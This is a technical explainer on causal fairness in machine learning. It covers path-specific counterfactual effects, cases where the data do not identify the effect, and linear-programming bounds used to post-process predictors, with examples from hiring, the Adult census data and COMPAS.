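# Post-processing predictors for fairness by minimising worst-case bounds on causal effects

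## Path-specific counterfactual effects and why data may not fix them

Causal fairness, a branch of machine learning research, treats a decision as unfair to the extent that a protected attribute, such as sex or race, causally influences it by a route that people regard as illegitimate. Post-processing can reduce this influence by adjusting a trained predictor's outputs without changing the predictor itself. However, observed data often only narrow the size of the unfair influence to a range. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, suggested adjusting the outputs against the worst value in that range, and left the method for future work.

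### A hiring decision

*Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an employer who uses a predictor to select applicants for physically demanding work. An applicant's sex can affect the prediction directly, if sex is one of the inputs, and indirectly, through the applicant's number of children and physical strength. Rejecting women because they are women is discriminatory, and so is rejecting them because they have or may have children. Rejecting people who are not strong enough for the job may be acceptable, even though it leads to different rejection rates for women and men.

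Simple remedies handle this badly. If the employer equalises the two rejection rates, it may have to reject a much stronger man in favour of a weaker woman. If it deletes sex from the inputs, sex still has some influence through the number of children. Deleting both inputs is safer but can discard useful information, since the number of children may depend only slightly on sex and mostly on other things that matter for the job.

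Deleting the protected attribute can even create unfairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes an insurer who prices policies by whether the customer drives a red car. In this example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, so a price based on the car alone overcharges them. A linear regression on both car and race corrects for this preference and is counterfactually fair.

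### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Separating the routes requires a structural causal model, which consists of a function for each observed variable and a probability distribution over unobserved random inputs. Each function computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and from those inputs. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the hiring case, arrows run from sex (S) to number of children (D), strength (M) and the prediction (Ŷ). Arrows also run from qualifications (Q) to D, M and Ŷ, and from D and M to Ŷ. D and M are mediators because S affects them and they affect Ŷ. The function for Ŷ is the predictor, which its owner can query, but the functions for D and M are unknown.

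A hidden confounder is an unobserved common cause of two or more observed variables. For example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, and Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues suggest economic prosperity as the likely common cause in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023).

An intervention replaces the function for one variable with a constant, and the effects follow the arrows of the causal graph. This differs from observing the same value, as *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a lawn sprinkler. Seeing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes is evidence about the season, and hence about rain, but switching it on for ten minutes is evidence about neither.

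A counterfactual question combines observation and intervention: given what we know about this woman, what would the predictor have done if she had been a man? Kusner and colleagues set out the standard three steps. One infers the unobserved inputs from the facts, changes S, and recomputes everything downstream. As an illustration, take the equations that Chikahara and colleagues use, with S = 0 for women and 1 for men:

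D = S + U_D · Q  and  M = 3S + 0.5Q + U_M

Suppose a woman has Q = 2, D = 1 and M = 2. Her unobserved inputs must then be U_D = 0.5 and U_M = 1, and setting S to 1 gives D = 2 and M = 5. Suppose also that an invented predictor computes the score Q + M + 2S − D and hires anyone who scores 5 or above. Her actual score is 3, so she is rejected. If S changes along every path, her score is 7 and she is hired. If S changes only along the unfair paths, which are the direct path and the path through children, her strength stays at 2, her score is 4 and she is still rejected. With a cut-off of 4, the change along the unfair paths alone would have been enough to get her hired.

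The two ways of changing S correspond to two notions of fairness. Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness, which requires an individual's distribution of predictions to stay the same when S changes along all paths. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018; published in 2019 with Chiappa as sole author) limited the requirement to unfair paths. Its motivating case was graduate admission at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa and Gillam do not count that effect of sex as unfair.

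Someone has to list the unfair paths before the mathematics can be applied. According to *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026), the approach lets institutions decide which paths are admissible. The choice is not always obvious. A lender may think it reasonable to consider whether an applicant has a job, but in one of the models Kusner and colleagues discuss, employment depends partly on whether the person hiring is prejudiced.

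### The path-specific counterfactual effect

Wu and colleagues put these notions into one formula. Let π be a set of causal paths from S to Ŷ, and let o be the factual condition, meaning the observed facts that pick out the person or group in question. The path-specific counterfactual effect of changing S from s0 to s1 is

PCE_π(s1, s0 | o) = P(ŷ under s1 along π and s0 along the other paths | o) − P(ŷ under s0 | o)

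where ŷ is the decision of interest, such as an offer of employment. Both terms concern the same people, those with facts o. The second is their chance of the decision if S were s0 throughout. The first is their chance if the paths in π behaved as though S were s1. The predictor is fair for this group when |PCE| ≤ τ, where the fairness threshold τ is the largest effect that its owner or a regulator will tolerate. In their experiments Wu and colleagues set τ to 0.1, or ten percentage points.

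Different choices of π and o recover older definitions:

| Notion | Paths π | Factual condition o |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | All paths from S to Ŷ | None (whole population) |
| Direct discrimination | S → Ŷ only | None, or S |
| Indirect discrimination | Paths through attributes that cannot be justified as grounds for the decision | None, or S |
| Counterfactual fairness | All paths | S and all other attributes |
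| Individual indirect discrimination | As for indirect discrimination | S and all other attributes |

Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier work on the notion in the last row. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still defines its direct and indirect effects by conditioning on S alone. In the hiring example, π contains two paths, S → Ŷ and S → D → Ŷ.

The factual condition o matters because an average effect of zero over all applicants is compatible with a large advantage for some and an equally large disadvantage for others, as Chikahara and colleagues point out. Fairness to individuals therefore requires a detailed o, but that detail makes the effect hard to determine.

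### When the data do not determine the effect

The worked example above used known equations for D and M. In practice there are only records, and each record contains a person's number of children as a woman or as a man, but not both. The records may still be enough if the effect is identifiable, meaning that the data distribution and the causal graph determine it uniquely. To prove that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to find two causal models with the same graph and data distribution but different values of the effect. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, illustrate the problem with smoking and lung cancer. The two could be correlated because smoking causes cancer, or because a genetic predisposition leads to both, in which case stopping people from smoking would not prevent cancer.

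Three graph patterns cause the trouble, and each has a nickname.

In the **bow** graph, S affects another variable and a hidden confounder affects both. Let S be race and W schooling, with an arrow from S to W, an arrow from W to Ŷ, and an unobserved aspect of family history that affects both S and W. Suppose half of all applicants have S = 0 and W = 0, the other half have S = 1 and W = 1, and the predictor hires those with W = 1. Two different causal explanations could produce these same records. If race alone determines schooling, changing S from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a job from 0 to 1. If family history determines both race and schooling, and race has no effect on schooling, the same change has an effect of 0.

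Shpitser and Pearl describe graphs in which one can recover the effect despite a hidden confounder, for instance when the whole effect passes through an observed mediator that the confounder does not directly affect. They also characterise exactly which graphs make recovery impossible, and the bow is the simplest of them.

**The w pattern** needs no hidden confounder. It arises when the factual condition includes something that S changes. For example, suppose that in the graph S → D → Ŷ, D now records only whether an applicant has children, and the predictor hires exactly those who have none. The two models below each divide applicants into three equally large types, and we cannot tell from a record which type an applicant belongs to.

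| Share of applicants | Model A: children if a woman / if a man | Model B: children if a woman / if a man |
|---|---|---|
| One third | No / yes | Yes / yes |
| One third | Yes / no | Yes / no |
| One third | Yes / no | No / no |

In both models two thirds of women and one third of men have children, so both fit the same data. Changing S from woman to man also has the same average effect in both, raising the hiring rate from one third to two thirds. But the effects differ for women with and without children. A woman with children would certainly have been hired as a man under Model A, an effect of 1, but would have had only a one-half chance under Model B. A woman without children would not have been hired as a man under Model A, an effect of −1, but would still have been hired under Model B, an effect of 0.

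The numbers in the table come from a construction by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. Their two models produce the same observational data and the same results in every possible experiment, so even if an experimenter could assign sex at random, the outcomes would not distinguish Model A from Model B. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, explain that this is because no experiment can both give a person a treatment and withhold it.

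Conditioning is harmless when S does not affect the attributes conditioned on. In the hiring graph, for example, one can condition on qualifications without creating the w-graph. Counterfactual fairness, the most individual notion of fairness, is the most exposed to this problem because it conditions on all of a person's attributes, including mediators.

In the **kite** graph, one variable lies on both a fair and an unfair path, and the effect can be unidentifiable for the whole population, even without conditioning on observed facts. Suppose S affects whether an applicant has taken a career break (B). The break affects the decision directly (S → B → Ŷ), which counts as unfair, and through work experience E (S → B → E → Ŷ), which counts as fair. Measuring the unfair effect requires giving the predictor the career-break status a person would have had as a man and the experience the same person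 would have had as a woman.

The same table can be used with "children" replaced by "career break". Suppose applicants have enough experience exactly when they took no break, and the predictor hires those who have both no break and enough experience. If everyone were a woman, it would hire one third of applicants. If S were changed to man along the unfair path only, it would hire those who would have avoided a break both as a man and as a woman. No applicants in Model A fit that description, but one third of those in Model B do. The effect is therefore −1/3 in Model A and 0 in Model B.

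Avin and colleagues call a variable in B's position a "recanting witness", because it behaves as if S had one value along one path and another value along the other. In their example, the drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics that patients then take. The part of AZT's effect that involves the antibiotics is not identifiable. They also proved a converse, that experimental data determine a path-specific effect if there are no hidden confounders and no recanting witness.

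### Bounds instead of a single number

Stronger assumptions can restore a unique answer. If all the functions are linear, every counterfactual is identifiable from experiments, as Shpitser and Pearl note. Chikahara and colleagues observe that earlier methods for individual fairness, including that of Chiappa and Gillam, assume that each variable is a function of its causes plus a separate noise term. The equation for D in the worked example violates this assumption because its noise multiplies Q. The records often contain little evidence for such assumptions, and a predictor corrected under a false one can remain unfair.

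The alternative is to report bounds, which are the smallest and largest values of the effect among all causal models that fit the data and the assumptions. Take the women with children in the table. Two thirds of applicants would have children if they were women, and two thirds would have none if they were men. These groups overlap in at least one third of the population and at most two thirds. Dividing by two thirds gives an effect between 1/2 and 1. For women without children, the same reasoning gives −1 to 0. Models A and B give the end values of both ranges, so the bounds are tight, meaning no narrower range would be valid.

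With τ = 0.1, the predictor is certainly unfair to women with children, since even the lower bound exceeds the threshold. For women without children, the data are not enough to determine whether it is unfair. More records of the same sort would not help, because the range between the bounds exists because the mechanism is unknown, not because the sample is small. For larger graphs, Wu and colleagues compute the bounds by linear programming.

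### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

There are three ways to make an unfair predictor fairer. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by extracting a representation of each person that omits information about the protected attribute. In-processing changes the training itself, as Chikahara and colleagues do by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing changes only the outputs of the trained model, here the base predictor.

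An organisation may have no choice but to post-process a model's predictions. A bank that licenses a credit score from a supplier sees the score and the applicant's file, but not the training data or the model's parameters. Even an owner with full access may find retraining too expensive, or may not want to repeat the testing and approval that the existing model has passed.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) is a recent method of this type for predictors that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. It adjusts the scores that determine the set so that the set does not change when the protected attribute does, and it needs no retraining. Its guarantee assumes an invertible causal model, roughly one in which the observed values determine the unobserved inputs, so the ambiguity between Models A and B does not arise. It also treats every path as unfair and leaves path-specific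 fairness to future work.

Wu and colleagues propose a method for cases where some paths are fair and the effect is not identifiable. It uses a post-processing mapping, a table that gives the probability of each final decision for every combination of base prediction and predictor inputs. For any candidate mapping, an inner maximisation finds the causal model with the largest unfair effect among all those that fit the data. An outer minimisation then chooses the mapping that keeps both the prediction loss and this worst-case effect small. The two searches have to run together because changing the mapping can change which causal model is the worst. If the worst-case effect is within the threshold, so is the true effect, provided that the causal graph is right and the data are representative. However, the owner may give up accuracy to guard against a causal model that is false.

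## Bounding the effect with a linear program

The inner maximisation has to search all causal models that fit the data. There are infinitely many, because a model's unobserved inputs may take any number of values and its functions may have any form. Wu and colleagues make the search finite by turning it into a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software can find the exact optimum of such a problem. Their main tool, the response-function variable, comes from a 1994 paper by Balke and Pearl on counterfactual probabilities.

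### Response-function variables

In the earlier graph S → D → Ŷ, D records whether an applicant has children, and the predictor hires exactly those who have none. Many unobserved things influence D, such as health, income and luck. But for any one person, together they determine only whether that person would have children as a woman and whether the same person would have children as a man, so there are four possible rules for how D depends on S.

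| Value of R_D | Children if a woman | Children if a man |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |

Two people in the same row may have very different lives, but the model treats them identically with respect to D. The four-valued variable R_D can therefore replace all the unobserved inputs of D.

The same counting works for any discrete variable V. If V has |V| possible values and its observed causes can take |PA_V| combinations of values, a rule assigns one value of V to each combination, so there are |V|^|PA_V| possible rules. A binary variable has 2² = 4 rules with one binary cause, 2⁴ = 16 with two, and 2⁸ = 256 with three. A variable without observed causes has one rule for each of its values.

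Let r be a list of rules, one for each variable in the graph, and let P(r) be the share of the population that follows r. The distribution P(r) is the only unknown left. It also accounts for hidden confounders, which make the rules for different variables dependent. For example, if something unobserved affects both S and D, the four rules for D may occur in different proportions among women and men.

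### Why the data and the effect are linear in P(r)

Once we know r, nothing random remains. The rule for S gives the value of S, the rule for D turns it into a value of D, and so on along the arrows. Each list r thus produces exactly one complete record v, and the share of such records in the data is

P(v) = sum of P(r) over all lists r that produce v.

This is a sum of unknowns, so each possible record gives one linear equation. The equation contains no products of unknowns because P(r) is the probability of the whole list, not of a single rule.

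The effect takes more work to calculate because it combines a factual condition with two hypothetical settings of S. For each list r, the steps are as follows.

1. Check whether r produces the observed facts o. If it does not, leave it out.
2. Compute the decision with S set to s0 along all paths.
3. Compute the decision with S set to s1 along the unfair paths π and to s0 along the others. A recanting witness, such as the career break in the kite graph, needs two values here. The same rule gives one value from s1 and another from s0, and each later variable receives the value that belongs to its path.
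4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3. With a decision coded as 1 or 0, the difference c(r) is 1, 0 or −1.

Adding up over the population gives

PCE = (1 / P(o)) × sum of c(r) P(r) over all lists r that produce o.

The data determine P(o), so it is a known number and the effect is also a weighted sum of the unknowns.

### The program and its bounds

The linear program of Wu and colleagues is then:

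- maximise (for the upper bound) or minimise (for the lower bound) the PCE,
- subject to P(v) matching the data for every possible record v,
- with all P(r) at least 0 and summing to 1.

The earlier example of women with children illustrates the method. Suppose first that S and D have no hidden confounder, so women and men have the same mix of rules, with shares p0, p1, p2 and p3. Two thirds of women and one third of men have children, so p2 + p3 = 2/3 and p1 + p3 = 1/3. Since the shares also sum to 1, they depend on a single free number t, with p0 = p3 = t, p1 = 1/3 − t and p2 = 2/3 − t. No share can be negative, so t must lie between 0 and 1/3. A woman with children follows rule 2 or rule 3, and becoming a man would get her hired only under rule 2, so the effect is p2 / (p2 + p3) = 1 − 3t/2. Its maximum is 1, at t = 0, and its minimum is 1/2, at t = 1/3. These two solutions are Models A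 and B.

If a hidden confounder affects both S and D, the mix of rules may differ between women and men. There are then eight unknowns instead of four, and the men's records no longer constrain the mix among women. Any division of the women with children between rules 2 and 3 fits the data, so the bounds widen to 0 and 1.

No other method can give tighter valid bounds from the same information. Every causal model with discrete observed variables corresponds to some P(r) that gives the same data and the same effect, so the program covers all of them. Every P(r) that satisfies the constraints is also a causal model, with r as its unobserved input, so each end of the interval is the effect in some possible model.

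This argument assumes that the graph allows any two variables to share a hidden confounder. If the graph excludes some confounders, the corresponding rules must be independent, and the program as stated does not enforce this. Its interval is still valid but may be much too wide.

*A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) gives an example with three binary variables in a chain, X → W → Y, and a hidden confounder of X and W only. Y equals 1 with probability 0.4 when W = 0 and 0.6 when W = 1. Allowing the confounder to affect Y as well gives bounds of −0.480 and 0.520 on the effect of X on Y. Assuming instead that Y has its own independent noise narrows the bounds to −0.080 and 0.120.

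The example closely fits the case of a predictor if X is the protected attribute and Y the decision, though it is not itself about fairness. A predictor computes its output from its recorded inputs, perhaps with a random draw, so a hidden confounder can affect the output only through those inputs. Leaving this knowledge out of the program makes the bounds much wider. In Bellot's example, their width is 1 instead of 0.2.

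### Results on synthetic data and on Adult

Wu and colleagues tested the program on two synthetic datasets with four binary variables: S, two mediators W and A, and the decision Ŷ. They chose the functions and the distributions of the unobserved inputs at random. In the first dataset, one hidden confounder with 100 possible values affects the variables, and in the second, all unobserved inputs are independent. The unfair paths are S → Ŷ and S → W → A → Ŷ. Because they knew the complete models, they could compute the true effects and compare them with the bounds.

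The second dataset also has bounds from two earlier methods by some of the same authors, one for path-specific effects and one, in closed form, for counterfactual fairness. The last column below applies the threshold τ = 0.1 to the new bounds.

| Data | Effect | True value | Earlier bounds | Linear program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | Path-specific, group 1 | 0.1507 | – | −0.4548 to 0.5452 | Undecided |
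| Confounded | Path-specific, group 2 | −0.0928 | – | −0.5565 to 0.4435 | Undecided |
| Confounded | Path-specific, group 3 | 0.0561 | – | −0.5065 to 0.4935 | Undecided |
| Confounded | Path-specific, group 4 | 0.0548 | – | −0.4598 to 0.5402 | Undecided |
| Unconfounded | Path-specific, everyone | 0.1793 | −0.2605 to 0.2656 | 0.1772 to 0.1836 | Unfair |
| Unconfounded | All paths, group 1 | 0.3438 | 0.0878 to 0.5049 | 0.0878 to 0.5049 | Undecided |
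| Unconfounded | All paths, group 2 | −0.0557 | −0.4383 to −0.0212 | −0.0783 to −0.0212 | Fair |
| Unconfounded | All paths, group 3 | 0.2318 | −0.1192 to 0.2979 | 0.1282 to 0.2847 | Unfair |
| Unconfounded | All paths, group 4 | 0.0800 | −0.2101 to 0.2070 | 0.0110 to 0.1499 | Undecided |

Every interval contains the true value, but on the confounded data all four have a width of exactly 1. An interval that wide cannot fit between −τ and τ when τ is below 0.5, so the bounds cannot show that a group is treated fairly at those thresholds. Since all four intervals contain 0, they also cannot show unfairness at any threshold. At τ = 0.1, one of the four groups is treated unfairly, but the bounds do not distinguish it from the three that are treated fairly.

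The width follows from the set-up. Everyone in a group has S = s0, so their chance of the decision under s0 is the rate in their records, which is 0.4548 for group 1. Their chance under s1 along the unfair paths could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because the data don't identify anyone with their hidden characteristics and S = s1. Subtracting 0.4548 from that range gives −0.4548 to 0.5452. Knowing the predictor's function might narrow the interval, since the chance under s1 would then have to be one of the values the predictor outputs for s1.

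On the unconfounded data, the new bounds decide three of the five cases, compared with none for the earlier bounds. The width of the path-specific interval falls from about 0.53 to 0.0064. The improvement depends heavily on knowing there is no hidden confounder. With an unrestricted P(r), the four groups would again have intervals of width 1.

The real data come from Adult, a set of US census records with 65,123 people and 11 attributes. Wu and colleagues kept seven attributes, made them all binary, and bounded the effect along all paths for eight groups defined by age, education and marital status. The new bounds are narrower than the closed-form ones for six groups and identical for two. For one group, the interval narrowed from 0.1676–0.5289 to 0.4419–0.5289.

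At τ = 0.1, four of the eight groups are certainly treated unfairly, one is certainly treated fairly, and three remain undecided. The older bounds already classified all but one group the same way, and that group's lower bound rose from 0.0541 to 0.1498. The practical gain on Adult is therefore smaller than on the synthetic data. Adult also has no known true effect to compare the bounds with, and since all the widths are far below 1, these results too depend on there being no hidden confounders.

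### Discrete variables and a known graph

The reviews NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper were favourable but criticised its scope. One reviewer objected that the method needs a given causal graph and discrete values, and another called it severely limited because it needs discrete values. A third noted that linear programming was already a known way to obtain such bounds and was unsure of the practical impact.

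The authors agreed that the method is limited to discrete variables. A continuous variable has infinitely many possible rules, so P(r) would have infinitely many entries, too many for an ordinary linear program. A continuous variable can always be binned, as in the Adult experiment, but a model with two age groups treats a 31-year-old and a 60-year-old alike.

Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, give bounds that avoid this, though for a simpler kind of effect, with one treatment, one outcome and no division into fair and unfair paths. They allow continuous outcomes without upper or lower limits. They start from the propensity score, the chance that a person with given characteristics has the treatment. If it is 0.8, forcing the treatment changes nothing for four fifths of such people, since they have it anyway, and only the remaining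 fifth can behave differently from what the data show. The distribution of outcomes under the intervention therefore differs from the observed one by at most 0.2 in total variation distance, which measures the largest difference in the probability of any event. Jung and Kang turn limits of this type into bounds on average outcomes.

The authors replied that their assumption about the causal graph is common in causal fairness research and that some algorithms learn graphs from data. This is true, but these algorithms often return a set of possible graphs instead of one, and the bounds hold only if the chosen graph is right.

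Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, replace the full causal graph with an order of the variables, such as sex before children before the hiring decision. They assume that any earlier variable may affect any later one and that hidden confounders may link all of them. A linear program still gives the tightest bounds possible under these weaker assumptions. The method covers nested counterfactuals, which are used to define path-specific effects. An example is the decision on a woman if she had the number of children she would have had as a man.

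The order of the variables follows from the question itself. For example, asking what a man's number of children would do to the decision presupposes that sex comes before children and children before the decision. Rossetto and Antonucci prove that if several orders are compatible with a question, they all give the same bounds. These bounds are usually wider than those from a fully specified graph, where each missing arrow or confounder excludes some models.

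### The number of rules and how to reduce it

The third limit is the size of the program. Suppose the five variables in the hiring graph, qualifications Q, children D, strength M, sex S and decision Ŷ, are all binary. S and Q have no observed causes, so they have two rules each. D and M have two causes and 16 rules each, and Ŷ has four causes and 65,536 rules. The product of these counts is about 67 million lists r, each with its own unknown P(r), while the data give only 32 equations. A fifth binary cause of Ŷ would give Ŷ alone more than four billion rules.

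Wu and colleagues point out that many of these rules are unnecessary. When a hidden confounder makes the effect unidentifiable, only the variables it affects need a response-function variable. When a kite graph is the cause, only the recanting witness needs one. For the other variables, the conditional probabilities from the data suffice. In the hiring graph, the largest reduction comes from the predictor. If the predictor's owner knows its function, its 65,536 rules reduce to one, and 1,024 lists remain.

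Shridharan and Iyengar (2023), in *Scalable Computation of Causal Bounds*, found a more general reduction. They divide the variables into context variables, such as a patient's age and sex, which have no observed causes, and all the others, which may share a hidden confounder. If two lists of rules give the same record for every possible context, the data cannot distinguish them, so the program can pool their shares into one unknown without changing the bounds. It assigns the whole pooled share to a list that makes the outcome occur when computing the upper bound, and to one that does not when computing the lower bound, if such a list exists.

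Shrinking the program would help little if it required listing all the original unknowns first, so Shridharan and Iyengar also show how to write down the smaller program directly. In one of their seven test problems, the number of unknowns falls from 130 million to about 2,300. Building the smaller program took two seconds, while a method that went through all the original lists had not finished after 20 minutes. In another problem, the number falls from 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ to 9.4 million, which still leaves the program too large to solve.

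For such cases the paper proposes a greedy method that computes approximate bounds. On five problems small enough to check, with 100 random instances each, the lower bound was exact in at least 99% of instances and the upper bound in at least 84%. Any error makes the interval too wide, which is safe for someone who wants to guarantee fairness but could make the adjustment of the predictor stricter than necessary. The method does not apply when the factual condition includes variables other than the context, such as mediators. The paper also does not treat effects along selected paths, so applying its reduction to path-specific fairness would take further work.

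Shridharan and Iyengar's graphs do not exclude any confounder among the non-context variables. If a graph does exclude some, certain rules become independent. The probability of two independent rules occurring together is the product of their probabilities, and a product of unknowns is not linear. Bellot works out when these products disappear. In the chain X → W → Y, for example, Y is free of hidden confounding. If the question concerns Y under only one setting at a time, the data supply everything the program needs about Y, and the rest is linear. If the question concerns the same person's Y under two settings at once, the unknown probabilities of Y's rules stay in the program and are multiplied by those of W's rules.

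This matters for individual fairness, where the factual condition fixes the mediators at their actual values, but the effect depends on the values they would have taken. With several unconfounded mediators, such products can remain. Bellot proves exactly which graphs and questions lead to a single linear program, for graphs in which each group of confounded variables has at most two hidden causes.

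Bellot's software, which applies this test before choosing a solver, took about a millisecond to bound P(Y = 1) under an intervention in the chain. Autobounds, a general program that handles products by repeatedly splitting the search space, reached the same bounds only at its 25-second time limit. As Rossetto and Antonucci note, the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large instances efficiently. According to *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026), general solvers may fail to converge in more complex settings.

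### Sampling error

The linear program of Wu and colleagues treats the proportions in the dataset as the exact probabilities in the population, but with a finite number of records they are only estimates. This could matter for the interval from 0.1772 to 0.1836, which is only 0.0064 wide, because a proportion estimated from 10,000 records has a standard error of up to 0.005. Estimates for the groups in a detailed factual condition are even less reliable, because those groups are much smaller than the full dataset. Sampling error can also leave the program without a solution, because the estimated proportions may slightly violate an independence that the graph requires.

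The simplest repair is to loosen the constraints. Shridharan and Iyengar allow each probability to differ from its estimate by up to a tolerance δ, chosen so that the true probabilities lie within δ of the estimates with high confidence. The bounds widen as δ grows. With a factual condition, P(o) is also uncertain, so the effect becomes a ratio of two unknown sums. Rescaling all the unknowns by one additional variable turns the problem back into a linear program. The solution also shows which estimated probabilities influence the bounds most, and hence where more data would help most.

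Resampling is an alternative. Bellot's software draws many new datasets from the original records, recomputes the bounds for each, and reports an interval that covers the effect with a chosen confidence. One example estimates the employment rate if everyone received job training, using data on 1,640 people and assuming that training never leaves anyone unemployed who would otherwise have a job. The bounds were 0.641 and 0.866, and the 95% interval was 0.622 to 0.881. Sampling error adds about 0.03 to the 0.225 gap between the bounds, so most of the uncertainty comes from the unknown mechanism.

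### A Bayesian alternative

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim treat both kinds of uncertainty together. They draw many models that fit the data and look at the spread of their effects, rather than searching for the most extreme model.

The algorithm first learns the possible causal graphs from the data with FCI, a standard method that allows for hidden confounders, and removes those that contradict domain knowledge. It then draws models for each remaining graph as follows.

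1. Start with random functions and give every value of the unobserved variables the same probability.
2. For each record, draw a value of the unobserved variables that could have produced it, with likelier values drawn more often.
3. Rebuild the functions so that they reproduce the records from these values.
4. Count how often each unobserved value occurs, and draw new probabilities around those frequencies.
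5. Compute the fairness effect in the resulting model, and return to step 2.

The early rounds are discarded because they still depend on the random start. From the others one takes the middle 95% of the effects.

This requires a limit on the number of values each unobserved variable can take. Rho and colleagues prove that, even with a fairly small limit, any causal model can be matched by one within the limit that has the same graph, data distribution and value of the effect. For four binary variables all in one confounded group, 17 values per unobserved variable are enough. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the 95% intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

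Unlike the bounds of a linear program, the resulting 95% interval can leave out models that fit the data perfectly. When models with different effects fit the data equally well, only the prior, the probabilities assigned to models before seeing the data, determines how often the algorithm draws each one, and additional records do not correct the prior. The inner maximisation must include the omitted models if they have the largest effect. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest effects in the sample, but a finite sample may not reach the true extremes, whereas a linear program does.

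### COMPAS

Rho and colleagues applied the algorithm to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They kept 4,000 draws after discarding 2,000. They counted a score above 5 out of 10 as high. The mediators were the severity of the charge and the number of prior offences, both coded as binary.

The learned graph contains no directed path from race to the score, either directly or through prior offences, so the direct and indirect effects of race are exactly zero and the score is counterfactually fair. Yet African-American defendants received high scores about 25 percentage points more often than others. The algorithm attributes this gap to hidden common causes of race and the score, with an interval of 0.235 to 0.277. Rho and colleagues argue that such a spurious effect should still be regarded as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's prediction,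 since the algorithm could be inferring, say, a defendant's neighbourhood. The path-specific counterfactual effect excludes spurious effects because it includes only what S causes. The zero effects are also only as credible as the graph, and the paper's introductory example does include an arrow from race to criminal record, because a judge may treat the same act more strictly when the defendant is Black.

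The results for age depend strongly on who is included. For defendants over 30, a change to under 30 along the direct path would raise the chance of a high score by between 3 and 45 percentage points. For all defendants together, a change from under 30 to over 30 along the same path would change that chance by between −0.4 and 9.8 points, so being older seems, if anything, to raise the score. At τ = 0.1, the direct effect of age would just pass for the whole population but would be undecided for the over-30s. Sampling conditional on the mediators did not converge for defendants under 30 with few prior offences.

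The learned graph has no direct path from sex to the score, and the interval for the indirect effect among men, −0.020 to 0.166, includes zero. The effect for individuals seems to change sign with their criminal record. A woman with at most two prior offences and a misdemeanour charge would have been between 8 and 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score as a man. For a woman with more than two prior offences and a felony charge, the same change would have made a high score between 2 and 41 percentage points less likely.

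## Post-processing a classifier with bounds as constraints

The linear program of Wu and colleagues measures unfairness but does not remove it. The earlier paper *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) does both in a narrower setting, where every path from S to the decision is treated as unfair and there are assumed to be no hidden confounders. It bounds the effect with a simple formula, then chooses a post-processing mapping that keeps the bounds within the fairness threshold. This is the working method closest to the min-max proposal.

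### When the effect is unidentifiable

The method protects people with a given profile z, which lists their values for some chosen attributes. For people with S = s0 and profile z, the effect of changing S to s1 is

effect(z) = P(ŷ under s1 | s0, z) − P(ŷ | s0, z).

The last term is the group's actual rate of positive decisions, which the records show. Whether the data determine the other term depends on the profile. Wu, Zhang and Wu sort the attributes other than S into three sets:

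- A, which affect the prediction but which S does not affect, such as qualifications in the hiring graph
- B, the mediators, such as number of children
- C, which S affects but which do not affect the prediction.

They then draw the causal graph twice, once for the actual world and once for a hypothetical world in which S is s1. The unobserved inputs and the attributes in A have the same values in both worlds. A mediator has the value b in the actual world and b′ in the hypothetical one, and the formula for the effect contains the probability that the same person has both values.

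If the profile leaves the mediator out, summing over b leaves only the distribution of b′, which can be observed among people who actually have S = s1. If the profile includes the mediator, the joint probability stays in the formula, which is the w pattern again. The paper concludes that the effect is unidentifiable exactly when the profile includes a mediator.

The derivation uses a graph in which C depends only on A and S, and the conclusion does not hold for all graphs. Suppose that all applicants with children receive child benefit and nobody else does, and that the profile records whether applicants receive the benefit but not whether they have children. The benefit has no influence on the prediction, so the effect is identifiable according to the criterion. But the women who receive the benefit are the women with children, for whom the effect was 1 in Model A and 1/2 in Model B. The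 profile must therefore also exclude consequences of the mediators.

### Bounds in closed form

Suppose the profile consists of a and b. The unknown term is then a weighted average:

P(ŷ under s1 | s0, a, b) = sum over b′ of w(b′) × P(ŷ | s1, a, b′).

Here w(b′) is the share of these people whose mediator would have the value b′ if S were s1. The rates P(ŷ | s1, a, b′) are known and the weights are not. Since the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the average cannot be smaller than its smallest term or larger than its largest. Subtracting the group's actual rate gives

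- upper bound = max over b′ of P(ŷ | s1, a, b′) − P(ŷ | s0, a, b)
- lower bound = min over b′ of P(ŷ | s1, a, b′) − P(ŷ | s0, a, b).

If the profile omits a, one finds the maximum for each value of a and averages the results over the people in the group. For mediators outside the profile, the ordinary average from the data is enough.

The maximum over b′ is already an inner maximisation, so no solver has to search for the worst case. Different causal models that fit the data weight the values of b′ differently, and the worst conceivable model puts all the weight on the value with the highest rate.

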